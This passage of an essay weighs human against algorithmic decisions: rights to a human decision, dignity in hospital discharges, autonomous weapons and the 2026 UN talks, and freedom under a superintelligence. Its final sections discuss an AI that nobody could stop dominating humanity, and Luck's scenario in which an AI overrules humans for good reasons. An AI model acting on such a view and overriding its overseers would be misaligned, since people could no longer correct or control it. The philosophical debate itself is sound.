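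Evidence from bail decisions is mixed on whether judges are more merciful than algorithms. The judge in Wisconsin was often more lenient than the risk score suggested, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation an algorithm could have jailed far fewer people than judges did. Officials can make an algorithm as lenient as they like, although people would not call that leniency forgiveness.

Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution.

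### A legal right to a human decision

European law has included a version of this idea since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who consents can still request human intervention and contest the result.

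The word "solely" matters because a lender can employ someone to approve whatever the computer recommends, then claim that a person decided. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of such a right. People might have a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, or to opt out and have a person decide from the start, or the law might exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. Human review meets the demand that someone be accountable, but only exclusion would satisfy the Vatican in the case of medical treatment. The governments of China, Canada, the United States and Uruguay, among others, have endorsed some form of the right. The paper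 also notes that it isn't always clear whether a decision is human or automated, and that teams of people and AI will make this harder to tell.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looks for a justification for a general right of this kind and doesn't find one. He considers whether people decide more accurately than machines, whether individuals have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, whether the state owes everyone reasoned and individual treatment, and whether machine decisions harm society as a whole. Huq argues against the right, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it.

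Huq denies that a human decider is always more respectful. Welfare offices and criminal courts deal with people in large numbers. An official may judge you in a few minutes, discuss your failings in front of others, and take a dislike to you. Some people would find an impersonal machine easier to bear. A human hearing also doesn't guarantee that you will understand what happened, because criminal procedure can baffle a defendant as much as any algorithm. Huq suspects that the wish for a human may turn out to be little more than an aesthetic preference that our children won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that people may come to demand decisions by AI.

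Huq takes the most sympathetic case for human review from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official checked. Huq agrees that this was wrong but thinks we should ask how human review affects errors across all cases. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled, and some studies found racial disparities grew too. Huq would prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

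The sentencing example is good evidence that people who are free to depart from a formula will do so inconsistently. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer who only checks whether the records are right, and Taylor needed only that kind of review.

### Does the word "dignity" add anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept*, a 2003 editorial in the *BMJ*, that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague slogans or restatements of a clearer principle, respect for persons and their autonomy. That principle requires doctors to obtain consent, keep confidences, and avoid discrimination and abuse. Huq makes a similar complaint about the law, citing a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five senses, including equality, liberty, and the status of an institution.

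This is a fair criticism of anyone who only appeals to "dignity", but Susienka also makes a definite claim that doesn't depend on the word. She says that someone facing a life-changing decision deserves a decision-maker who understands what the decision means for them.

The utilitarian's more threatening reply is that perhaps dignity explains nothing further once we have counted the pain of humiliation and the frustrated wishes of people who wanted a human to decide. To test this, imagine that a hospital rightly sends two patients home, the first on a doctor's decision and the second on a machine's. Neither patient asks, finds out or cares who or what decided. A utilitarian sees nothing wrong in either case. Susienka has to say that the second patient didn't get something he deserved. That is hard to believe about a hospital discharge and easier to believe about a life sentence, though some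 of the difference may come from our doubts that a machine would get the sentence right.

### Hurried officials and harmed patients

Many human decisions fail Susienka's test too. A referee who signs a ruling after five minutes isn't bearing much moral weight, and a tired doctor at the end of a night shift may not be either. Susienka would agree, since she writes that if a life-changing decision leaves us cold, then "so much the worse for us". She must therefore be defending a right to an attentive human being, which requires more than a signature. Giving ten minutes' thought to each of the 10,000 discharges would take a doctor about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year. A utilitarian would ask what else the doctor could do with that time, such as sitting with frightened patients.

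Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against arguing that machines must decide better because people decide so badly. They think this argument overlooks how complex human and machine decision-making are, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that a machine isn't good just because officials are careless. Still, someone who claims that human decisions respect dignity has to compare the machine with the officials people actually meet.

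The patients the doctors get wrong also have dignity. In the example, keeping the doctors means 200 more errors a year, each affecting a particular person. Huq mentions a similar case in Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to letting people choose where to look. They found defective pipes at a much lower rate. Families who went on drinking from the defective pipes that were missed could say that the city had failed to take them seriously.

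### Dignity as a felt cost

How much any of this matters to the hospital depends on what kind of consideration dignity is. A hedonistic utilitarian can count it as a feeling. Let c be the average distress that a patient feels because a machine made the decision, over and above any distress at having a doctor make it. The doctors cause 5,000 units of suffering a year, and the machine causes

3,000 + 10,000 × c

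The doctors are better if c is more than 0.2. A wrong discharge causes 10 units of harm, so patients would have to mind the machine, on average, more than a fiftieth as much as a wrong discharge, which isn't much. But if only one patient in ten minded, each of those who did would have to mind by more than 2 units.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion seemed to arise partly because people thought machines can't fully think or feel, and it persisted even when the decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

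Later studies measured respect more directly. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, gave people scenarios from six areas of personnel management, varying whether a human or an AI decided and whether the news was good or bad. People generally felt more respected when a human decided and when the news was good. On some measures they preferred good news from an AI to bad news from a person. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, in *Medical AI and human dignity*, ran a similar comparison in healthcare. Who decided mattered more for diagnosis, while the outcome mattered more for allocating scarce resources.

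The aversion has persisted since chatbots arrived. Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported four studies with about 2,600 participants in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). People trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Even when they agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make utilitarian machines popular. Yet raters in Dillion and colleagues' study, published the same year, preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's, so people can like an AI's advice without wanting an AI adviser. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some of their legislators with AI, although their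 answers may mostly reflect their opinion of those legislators.

Comparing a human with a machine also leaves out the arrangements governments are most likely to adopt, in which a person signs off on an AI-assisted decision. *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions* uses a more suitable design, varying the human decision-maker's involvement in scenarios from five domains.

But the hospital can't learn from ratings of imaginary cases whether c is above 0.2. It would do better to tell real patients the error rates, 5% for the doctor and 3% for the machine, and let each of them choose. A patient who picks the doctor accepts an extra two percentage points of risk, equivalent to 0.2 units. If she understands the numbers and cares only about her own suffering, she must mind the machine at least that much. An opt-out right would therefore let the hospital measure patients' distress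 at the machine and prevent most of it.

The hospital could also reduce c to zero by hiding the machine, as Asimov's Machines hid their control. Anyone who cares about dignity would think this made things worse, so they can't mean only a feeling by "dignity".

### Dignity as a side constraint

A side constraint holds even when breaking it would produce better results. If letting a machine decide violates one, the 2,000 units don't justify it, and neither would saving 5,000 with a machine that made no errors. The Vatican treats medical decisions this way.

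People who believe in side constraints have an answer about the 200 extra patients. They think dignity limits what we may do to people but doesn't require us to minimise harm. Most people who reject torture, for example, would refuse to torture one person even to prevent two others from being tortured. A doctor who makes an honest mistake harms the patient without treating him as less than a person.

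In the torture case, the constraint protects a victim from being harmed for other people's benefit, but in the hospital, the people it protects are the same people who can expect to suffer more because of it. Before anyone knows which patients will suffer an error, each of them can expect 0.5 units of suffering from the doctors and 0.3 from the machine. If all 10,000 understood this and asked for the machine, the hospital would have to refuse out of respect for them. Choosing the more accurate decider doesn't look much like selling oneself into slavery, which Kant ruled out because he thought people can't sign away their own dignity. Susienka herself wouldn't stop people from having an AI judge if they want one, and she mentions those who have suffered from biased human judges.

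The constraint may also add less than 2,000 units to the total, because it rules out delegating the decision to the machine but still lets doctors take its advice. Susienka objects to a doctor who only reports the machine's conclusion, but a doctor who considers it and adopts it as her own judgment is still deciding. In the earlier example, a doctor who stepped in only when she was sure brought the total down to 2,400 units, which was lower than the total with the machine alone. If doctors could do that, and gave each case some thought, respecting dignity would add nothing to the total. Susienka doubts that they would overrule the machine very often, since doing so takes effort and uses up the time the hospital bought the machine to save.

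### Dignity as a threshold

Many people want something in between, a constraint that normally holds but can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the threshold for overriding it is a loss of 100,000 units a year. The hospitals would lose only 2,000 by keeping to the constraint, so the doctors would go on deciding. But if 50 such hospital groups considered the question together, their combined loss would reach the threshold, and they could switch to the machine. Yet each patient would face the same risks as before, 5% from a doctor and 3% from the machine.

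To avoid this, we could set the threshold by what a single person stands to lose. If it were 1,000 units, ordinary discharge errors at 10 units each would never reach it, however many hospitals were involved. A fatal condition that doctors miss and a machine catches probably would. This fits the idea that dignity shouldn't give way to many small benefits. But it would forbid the hospitals to prevent 10-unit harms, however many there were, and nothing in it justifies choosing 1,000 units over 500.

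Susienka's position seems closest to a threshold view. She allows that using AI might sometimes be the best option all things considered, perhaps including in some cases where the alternative is a long delay. She doesn't say how long the delay would have to be, and she leaves it to public debate to settle which decisions need a human.

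## If robot soldiers killed fewer people, could it still be wrong to use them?

Susienka leaves the question of which decisions need a human to public debate. Governments have debated for more than a decade whether a human must make the decision to kill someone in war. If dignity requires a human decision-maker anywhere, it presumably does here. But the stakes are just as high for a utilitarian, because a machine that chose its targets better than soldiers do would save lives.

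Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), written for the UN, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify if the pilot chooses what to hit. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. People still decide to go to war and to switch the weapon on, so they delegate only the choice of target, but they may not know what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

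### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. (The US Army Research Office has funded some of his work.) Those laws require fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Arkin expects robots to make some mistakes, but fewer than people do.

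His best argument is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to see whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened father may die. A robot can wait, because if it waits too long, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

He also thinks that engineers can build robots without the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgement. He thinks robots could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was a fighter jet descending to attack, although the ship's computers showed it climbing.

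To show how soldiers behave now, Arkin cites a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% of the whole group thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Very angry respondents were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

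The link with anger supports Arkin, but the survey measured attitudes and mostly minor violence. It doesn't show how many civilians died because soldiers broke the law. Many civilians die because they are near the target of an attack that is lawful, or that commanders believe is lawful. If a war kills 1,000 civilians, 200 through crimes and panic and 800 in such attacks, robots that never commit crimes or panic would save 200. To save more, they would have to aim better than soldiers or hold fire when the law would let them shoot.

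Arkin has designed software meant to keep a robot from firing by default. He calls it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Before the robot can fire, the governor checks the proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the army's orders for that mission, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them. Even if it breaks none, the robot may fire only if its orders require it to attack that kind of target. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for the weapon and angle of attack that would do the least damage to anything else nearby.

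### What would have to be true for fewer civilians to die

The governor's decisions can only be as good as the information it receives. A man with a rifle might be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a fighter who wants to surrender but hasn't yet put the gun down. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a bridge or a general is worth, so somebody would have to supply a figure or a method for working it out.

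The army would also have to want patient robots. A robot that waits at a checkpoint gets blown up more often than one that shoots early, so an army running out of robots can set them to shoot sooner. The AI models in Payne's war games escalated even though they, too, lacked human anger.

Errors would also spread differently. A soldier who mistakes a wedding party for a militia makes that mistake once, and a colleague might stop him. If 5,000 robots run the same software, they will all make the same mistake until somebody notices.

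Suppose the robots pass all these tests. They could still increase the number of deaths by making wars more common. Imagine ten wars that would each kill 1,000 civilians if soldiers fought them, for a total of 10,000. Robots cut the number to 600 per war. If there are still ten wars, 4,000 people live who would otherwise have died, but if there are seventeen, the total rises to 10,200. In general, if robots cut deaths per war by a share r, wars can become up to

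1 / (1 − r)

times as frequent before more civilians die. With r at 40%, that is 1.67 times.

A utilitarian counts soldiers' deaths as well. If each war also kills 500 soldiers on each side, and robots spare all 500 on the side that uses them, deaths per war fall from 2,000 to 1,100. Wars could then become about 80% more frequent before total deaths rose. But sparing those 500 soldiers also makes a war easier to start, because voters have less reason to object if they don't expect their country's soldiers to die.

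Heyns took this worry seriously. He accepted that robots wouldn't act out of revenge or panic, or commit rape. But he thought comparing robots with troops on the ground could be misleading, because if the public wouldn't support sending troops, the alternative to sending robots may be not to fight at all. Remotely flown drones are some evidence for this, since the United States has used them for years in countries where it probably wouldn't have sent many soldiers.

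Some additional wars might be worth fighting. In 1994, outside governments did very little to stop the genocide in Rwanda, partly because American soldiers had died in Somalia the year before. Robots might have made those governments more willing to intervene. So a utilitarian would need to know which wars robots would make more likely, and how many, and nobody has good evidence about either.

### Killed by something that can't weigh a life

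Heyns also had an objection that doesn't depend on the number of deaths. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and therefore shouldn't have the power of life and death over people (quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). A soldier can understand what the person he shoots will lose, because he knows what it would be to die. A robot can't, even if it can apply a rule about when to shoot. Heyns added that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide to kill, no amount of technical skill can make it right. Dignity would then be a side constraint, and Arkin's figures wouldn't affect whether using the robots is wrong.

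The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from human rights law in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily, so in peacetime a court has to consider the particular case before the state may execute someone. Soldiers can't hold trials on a battlefield, but Asaro thinks a killing there is still arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He concludes that armies have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that the particular killing is legitimate. Without that judgment, the victim is killed without anyone having regarded him as a person. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* likewise found that fully autonomous weapons would undermine human dignity and threaten the rights to life and to a remedy.

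George Orwell described what it can mean for an enemy to regard you as a person. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he had in his sights a Fascist soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He explained that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

The man was a lawful target, so a robot that followed the laws of war perfectly might have killed him. This is awkward for Arkin, because the emotions he wants to remove sometimes save lives. We don't know how often. The survey from Iraq suggests that other emotions lead to deaths, and an army could program its robots to spare soldiers who pose no immediate threat. The running man would then have survived, though no one would have noticed that he was a fellow creature. A utilitarian sees no loss in that. Asaro's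 argument doesn't clearly imply one either, since it is about who may decide to kill, and the man would not have been killed.

### Respect between enemies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asks in *Robots and Respect* (2016) what soldiers owe to the people they are trying to kill. He builds on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel thought even the most extreme hostility can be compatible with treating an enemy as a person, as long as you direct it at him because of something he is doing, such as shooting at you. This explains why you may shoot a gunner but not torture his child to make him stop. On this view, the rules of war describe a relationship between people who recognise each other as people even as they fight.

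Sparrow worries that an autonomous weapon breaks this relationship, because there is no person on the other side of it. But he acknowledges that the relationship may hold between the enemy and the officer who sent the robot, so he puts more weight on what using a robot expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier's body causes him no pain, but it shows contempt for him, partly because people commonly understand it that way. Sparrow thinks sending a machine to kill people may express the same sort of contempt, by treating them like vermin.

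This explains why so many people find the idea repulsive, but it makes the objection depend on what people happen to think. Medieval knights are supposed to have despised the crossbow, and few people now think a soldier insults his enemy by shooting from a distance. If people came to see a robot's shot the same way, Sparrow's objection would lose most of its force. He accepts that conventions of respect can change, so his argument is a better case for a ban now than for a permanent one.

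A utilitarian can also count the effects of the contempt. People who feel that the enemy is exterminating them may fight longer and take revenge on prisoners.

### Shells and mines

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that a victim's dignity depends on what kills him. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he points out that it makes no difference to someone being bombed whether the plane has a pilot. He thinks people use the word "dignity" too loosely in this debate. Weapons can degrade people, for instance by keeping a whole village in constant terror, but a drone with a human pilot can do that too.

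The same point applies to older weapons. A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference ten miles away never sees the people it kills, and he doesn't regard any of them as a person in the way Orwell did. An anti-personnel mine involves even less human judgment, since the victim's weight sets it off, perhaps years after the soldier who buried it has died. If a death is undignified when no human being considered the victim, then armies have been inflicting undignified deaths for centuries.

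Opponents of robots can accept this about mines. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, and Heyns thought one reason was the objection to letting devices determine who dies, although campaigners mostly talked about the farmers and children who stepped on mines. Opponents find this harder to accept about artillery, which nobody proposes to ban. They usually answer that someone decided on that particular attack. The officer who ordered the shelling could ask who was likely to be there and whether the target was worth their lives, whereas an officer who releases an autonomous weapon doesn't know whom it will attack.

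But this is a matter of degree. In 1944 the Germans fired V-2 rockets at London that often landed miles from where they had aimed. An officer who lets a robot search one empty valley for tanks for ten minutes knows much more about whom he is likely to kill than the men who launched those rockets did. The moral difference seems to depend on how much a human being knew and considered before the attack. Both autonomous weapons and ordinary rockets can do badly by that standard.

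In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, advises campaigners for a ban not to rely on dignity alone. She agrees that these weapons can violate dignity in several senses of the word. But other weapons do so too, and the word has so many meanings that opponents of a ban can easily dispute arguments based on it. She says campaigners should also argue that the machines can't comply with the laws of war, and that they will make wars more likely and the world less stable.

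This seems right, and it makes the campaign more persuasive to utilitarians, who can accept both additional arguments. But if engineers built a robot that complied with the law, and treaties stopped it from making war more common, those arguments would fail, and only the objections from human judgement and dignity would be left.

### Would a civilian choose the robot?

In a hypothetical attack on a town of 10,000 civilians, human soldiers would kill 50 of them by mistake and robots would kill 30. Nobody knows in advance who will die, so each person faces a 0.5% risk from the soldiers or a 0.3% risk from the robots. If asked beforehand, most of the civilians would surely choose the robots, so it would be strange to make them run the higher risk out of respect for their dignity.

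As in the hospital, the best reply to Heyns and Asaro is the choice made by the people whose dignity they want to protect. It shows that most of us value a dignified death much less than not dying.

A hospital can let each patient choose between a doctor and a machine, but an army that attacks a town chooses for everyone there, including anyone who would rather take the extra risk of facing human soldiers than have a machine hunt them. The army also has its own reasons for wanting robots. If the townspeople would have chosen robots, that is some evidence that robots are better for them, but it doesn't mean they have given permission.

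The question also assumes that the attack will happen. If the army would attack with soldiers in 10% of crises and with robots in 20%, then each person's risk in a crisis is

- Soldiers: 0.10 × 0.5% = 0.05%
- Robots: 0.20 × 0.3% = 0.06%

A year before an attack, a civilian should want the army not to have robot soldiers, even though the night before it they should choose robots over human soldiers.

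If a machine can recognise civilians, an army might do better to use it only to block soldiers' shots than to let it fire. Arkin's governor could do this in a weapon that a person controls. Heyns and Asaro would have little reason to object, because they object to machines that decide to kill. The town would then have some protection from both human anger and mechanical error. This probably wouldn't work for every weapon, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, and an army that can't reach its drones will want them to carry on alone.

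States don't always accept people's choice between weapons, even when it is free and informed. Most soldiers would presumably rather lose their sight than their life. Yet a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't spare civilians, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Kantian might say that we may not do some things to people even with their agreement. A utilitarian can explain the ban more simply, because armies would have used the lasers as well as guns, adding blindness to the usual deaths. Either way, a government can't decide whether to allow two weapons just from knowing which one people would rather face.

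### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under that same convention. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

For a while, progress seemed possible. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

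The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so he isn't neutral, but his account is detailed. By Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that meant. Overnight this became a protocol, then an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and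 "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A group of government experts will do the work and can recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

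Some observers now want to negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule. Countries did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and got a strong treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mainly the countries least likely to build them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, said it regretted the outcome (ICRC, 2026). Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

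A utilitarian can easily support the ban on unpredictable weapons, because an army that can't foresee what a weapon will do can't limit the harm. The ban on targeting people is more contentious. It would allow a system that shoots down missiles but forbid the robot that Arkin hopes for, however few civilians it killed. Arkin and Heyns have both supported a moratorium, but Arkin thinks it should last only until robots can protect civilians better than soldiers do. The ICRC's ban would still apply after that.

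## Would people be free under wise and kind machines?

The argument from dignity concerns how a decision-maker treats the person whose case it decides, so a hospital can satisfy it by giving each patient an attentive doctor. The argument from freedom concerns who holds power. Suppose an AI runs a country and leaves every prison sentence and hospital discharge to a conscientious human, but could take back any of those decisions whenever it liked. Susienka would have little to complain about in any particular case, yet everyone in the country would live at the AI's mercy. Conversely, a discharge program might fail to respect a patient without ruling anyone, because the hospital can switch it off.

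### Freedom as non-domination

On one common view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that this isn't enough. A slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order can do what he wants, but the slave isn't free, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow.

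Pettit calls this wrong domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on what the powerful party decides, and nothing forces that party to follow the interests of the people affected as they see them. A tax in a well-run democracy interferes with people without dominating them, because they can challenge it in public and vote out the government that imposed it.

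Pettit also offers a rough way to detect domination, which he calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye, even if one is rich and the other poor, because neither has to flatter the other to stay safe.

A utilitarian can recognize many of the harms of being a slave to a kind master. The slave may be afraid or waste his life trying to please, and the master may turn cruel. But Philip Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even if he never worries and the master never changes, and a hedonistic utilitarian would find no harm in that case.

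### Sparrow on friendly AI

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow asks what would be wrong with that. He assumes for the sake of argument that people may build a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than they are at almost everything. Many who worry about this want to make the AI friendly, meaning that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow writes, "The pets of kind owners are still pets." He thinks a friendly superintelligence would still be a disaster, because it could interfere in our choices without reference to our interests.

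Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for our own good is still a dictator, and that the same is true of a friendly AI. He sees some merit in a more promising idea, that the AI could act like a civil service, asking people what they want and then carrying it out. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government has to give citizens reasons they accept, and if it fails, citizens have to be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one.

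Engineers might also try to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us. Sparrow replies that we would still depend on its wishes if it could harm us whenever it wanted to. To avoid this, the AI would have to be incapable of wanting to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence. He adds that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

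This last reply requires more security than people have now. Most armies could overthrow their governments, and a large enough group of citizens could enslave the rest. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that if the power of such a group counts as domination, nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. A defender of Pettit can answer that citizens who could unite but haven't aren't yet an agent with power over anyone. But an army is an agent, and in a stable democracy the generals don't seize power largely because they don't want to. If an army's dependable unwillingness to take over is enough to keep citizens free, an AI's might be too. However, a general who attempted a coup would need thousands of soldiers to obey him, and they could refuse, while a superintelligence that controlled its own factories and weapons wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

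Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against a single machine that people couldn't stop. It applies much less to a hospital that uses a discharge program or a city that uses robotaxis, because if anyone dominates people through those systems, it is the managers who own them.

### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) uses an analogy with air travel to explain why it matters whether Sparrow is right. People board planes because a safe landing is worth a small risk of a crash. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board whatever the odds. If life under a friendly superintelligence is like the hijacking, people can reject superintelligence without estimating how likely it is to be friendly.

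Luck restates Sparrow's argument like this:

1. We should want freedom.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. In that case, we should hope that nobody ever builds a friendly superintelligence, because it would dominate us.

He then puts God in place of the superintelligence. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks these traits imply perfect goodness. Such a God could interfere in any of our choices, and nobody could depose him or look him in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument works, we should also hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who hopes God does exist therefore has to reject one of its premises.

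Luck imagines a future in which technology corrupts people until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In one version, their AI can't act against human interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is obviously better, even though its AI dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as possible while leaving room for someone to overrule us for the right reasons.

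Parenting is an everyday example of power that nobody fully checks. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't raise children with the closeness children need without some of this power. She thinks we should accept it and keep it as small as we can.

The comparison with God won't persuade people who would rather there were no God, such as Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there isn't one. It also assumes a ruler whose goodness is certain. Swinburne derives God's goodness from his other qualities, but a company would build the AI and might build it badly. Luck admits that he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He claims only that, if it were, our loss of freedom wouldn't make its existence bad.

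The story about the aliens shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom, and Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. But the story includes only two options, an AI that can never oppose people and one that people can never control. It leaves out a galaxy in which several powers could restrain humanity and each other. Supporters of Pettit would normally try to protect the weak this way. The parenting example has a similar gap, because parents answer to courts and their children grow up, whereas humans would never become a superintelligence's equals.

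Utilitarians should find Luck's conclusion easy to accept, because he weighs freedom against other goods. They may think he gives freedom too much weight, though, since he treats losing it as bad even when that makes no one's life worse.

### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Luck's ideal ruler has power because it would use that power well. David Estlund, a political philosopher, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that this isn't enough to give anyone a right to rule. The case for rule by the wise, which goes back to Plato, rests on three claims: some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them; some people know better than others which decisions are better; and their knowledge entitles them to rule.

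Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but not the third. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know what you should have for lunch without having the right to make you eat it.

David Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that no reasonable point of view has grounds to reject. Rule by the wise fails this test, he argues, because people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. Any group we chose might also have a bias that nobody has identified. For example, educated voters may know more economics than others and still neglect what it is like to be poor. AIs raise both problems. People who already disagree about ethics will disagree about which AI reasons best about it, and AIs may share a hidden bias because a handful of companies train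 them on similar material.

Competence still matters to Estlund, who thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would. He also thinks someone can have authority over you without your consent if it would be wrong for you to withhold consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who orders you to help the injured may have such authority. An AI that coordinated rescuers after an earthquake might have it too. But everyone at the crash wants the injured to live. It is much harder to show that a citizen does wrong by refusing to let an AI write his country's constitution.

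A utilitarian will say that Estlund's question has no separate answer. If obeying a machine would lead to the most welfare, people ought to obey it, and there is no further fact about whether it has a right to their obedience. This view is consistent, but it means that Adelstein can't persuade someone like Estlund by giving more evidence of how wise AIs will be.

### Government by algorithms that citizens can't follow

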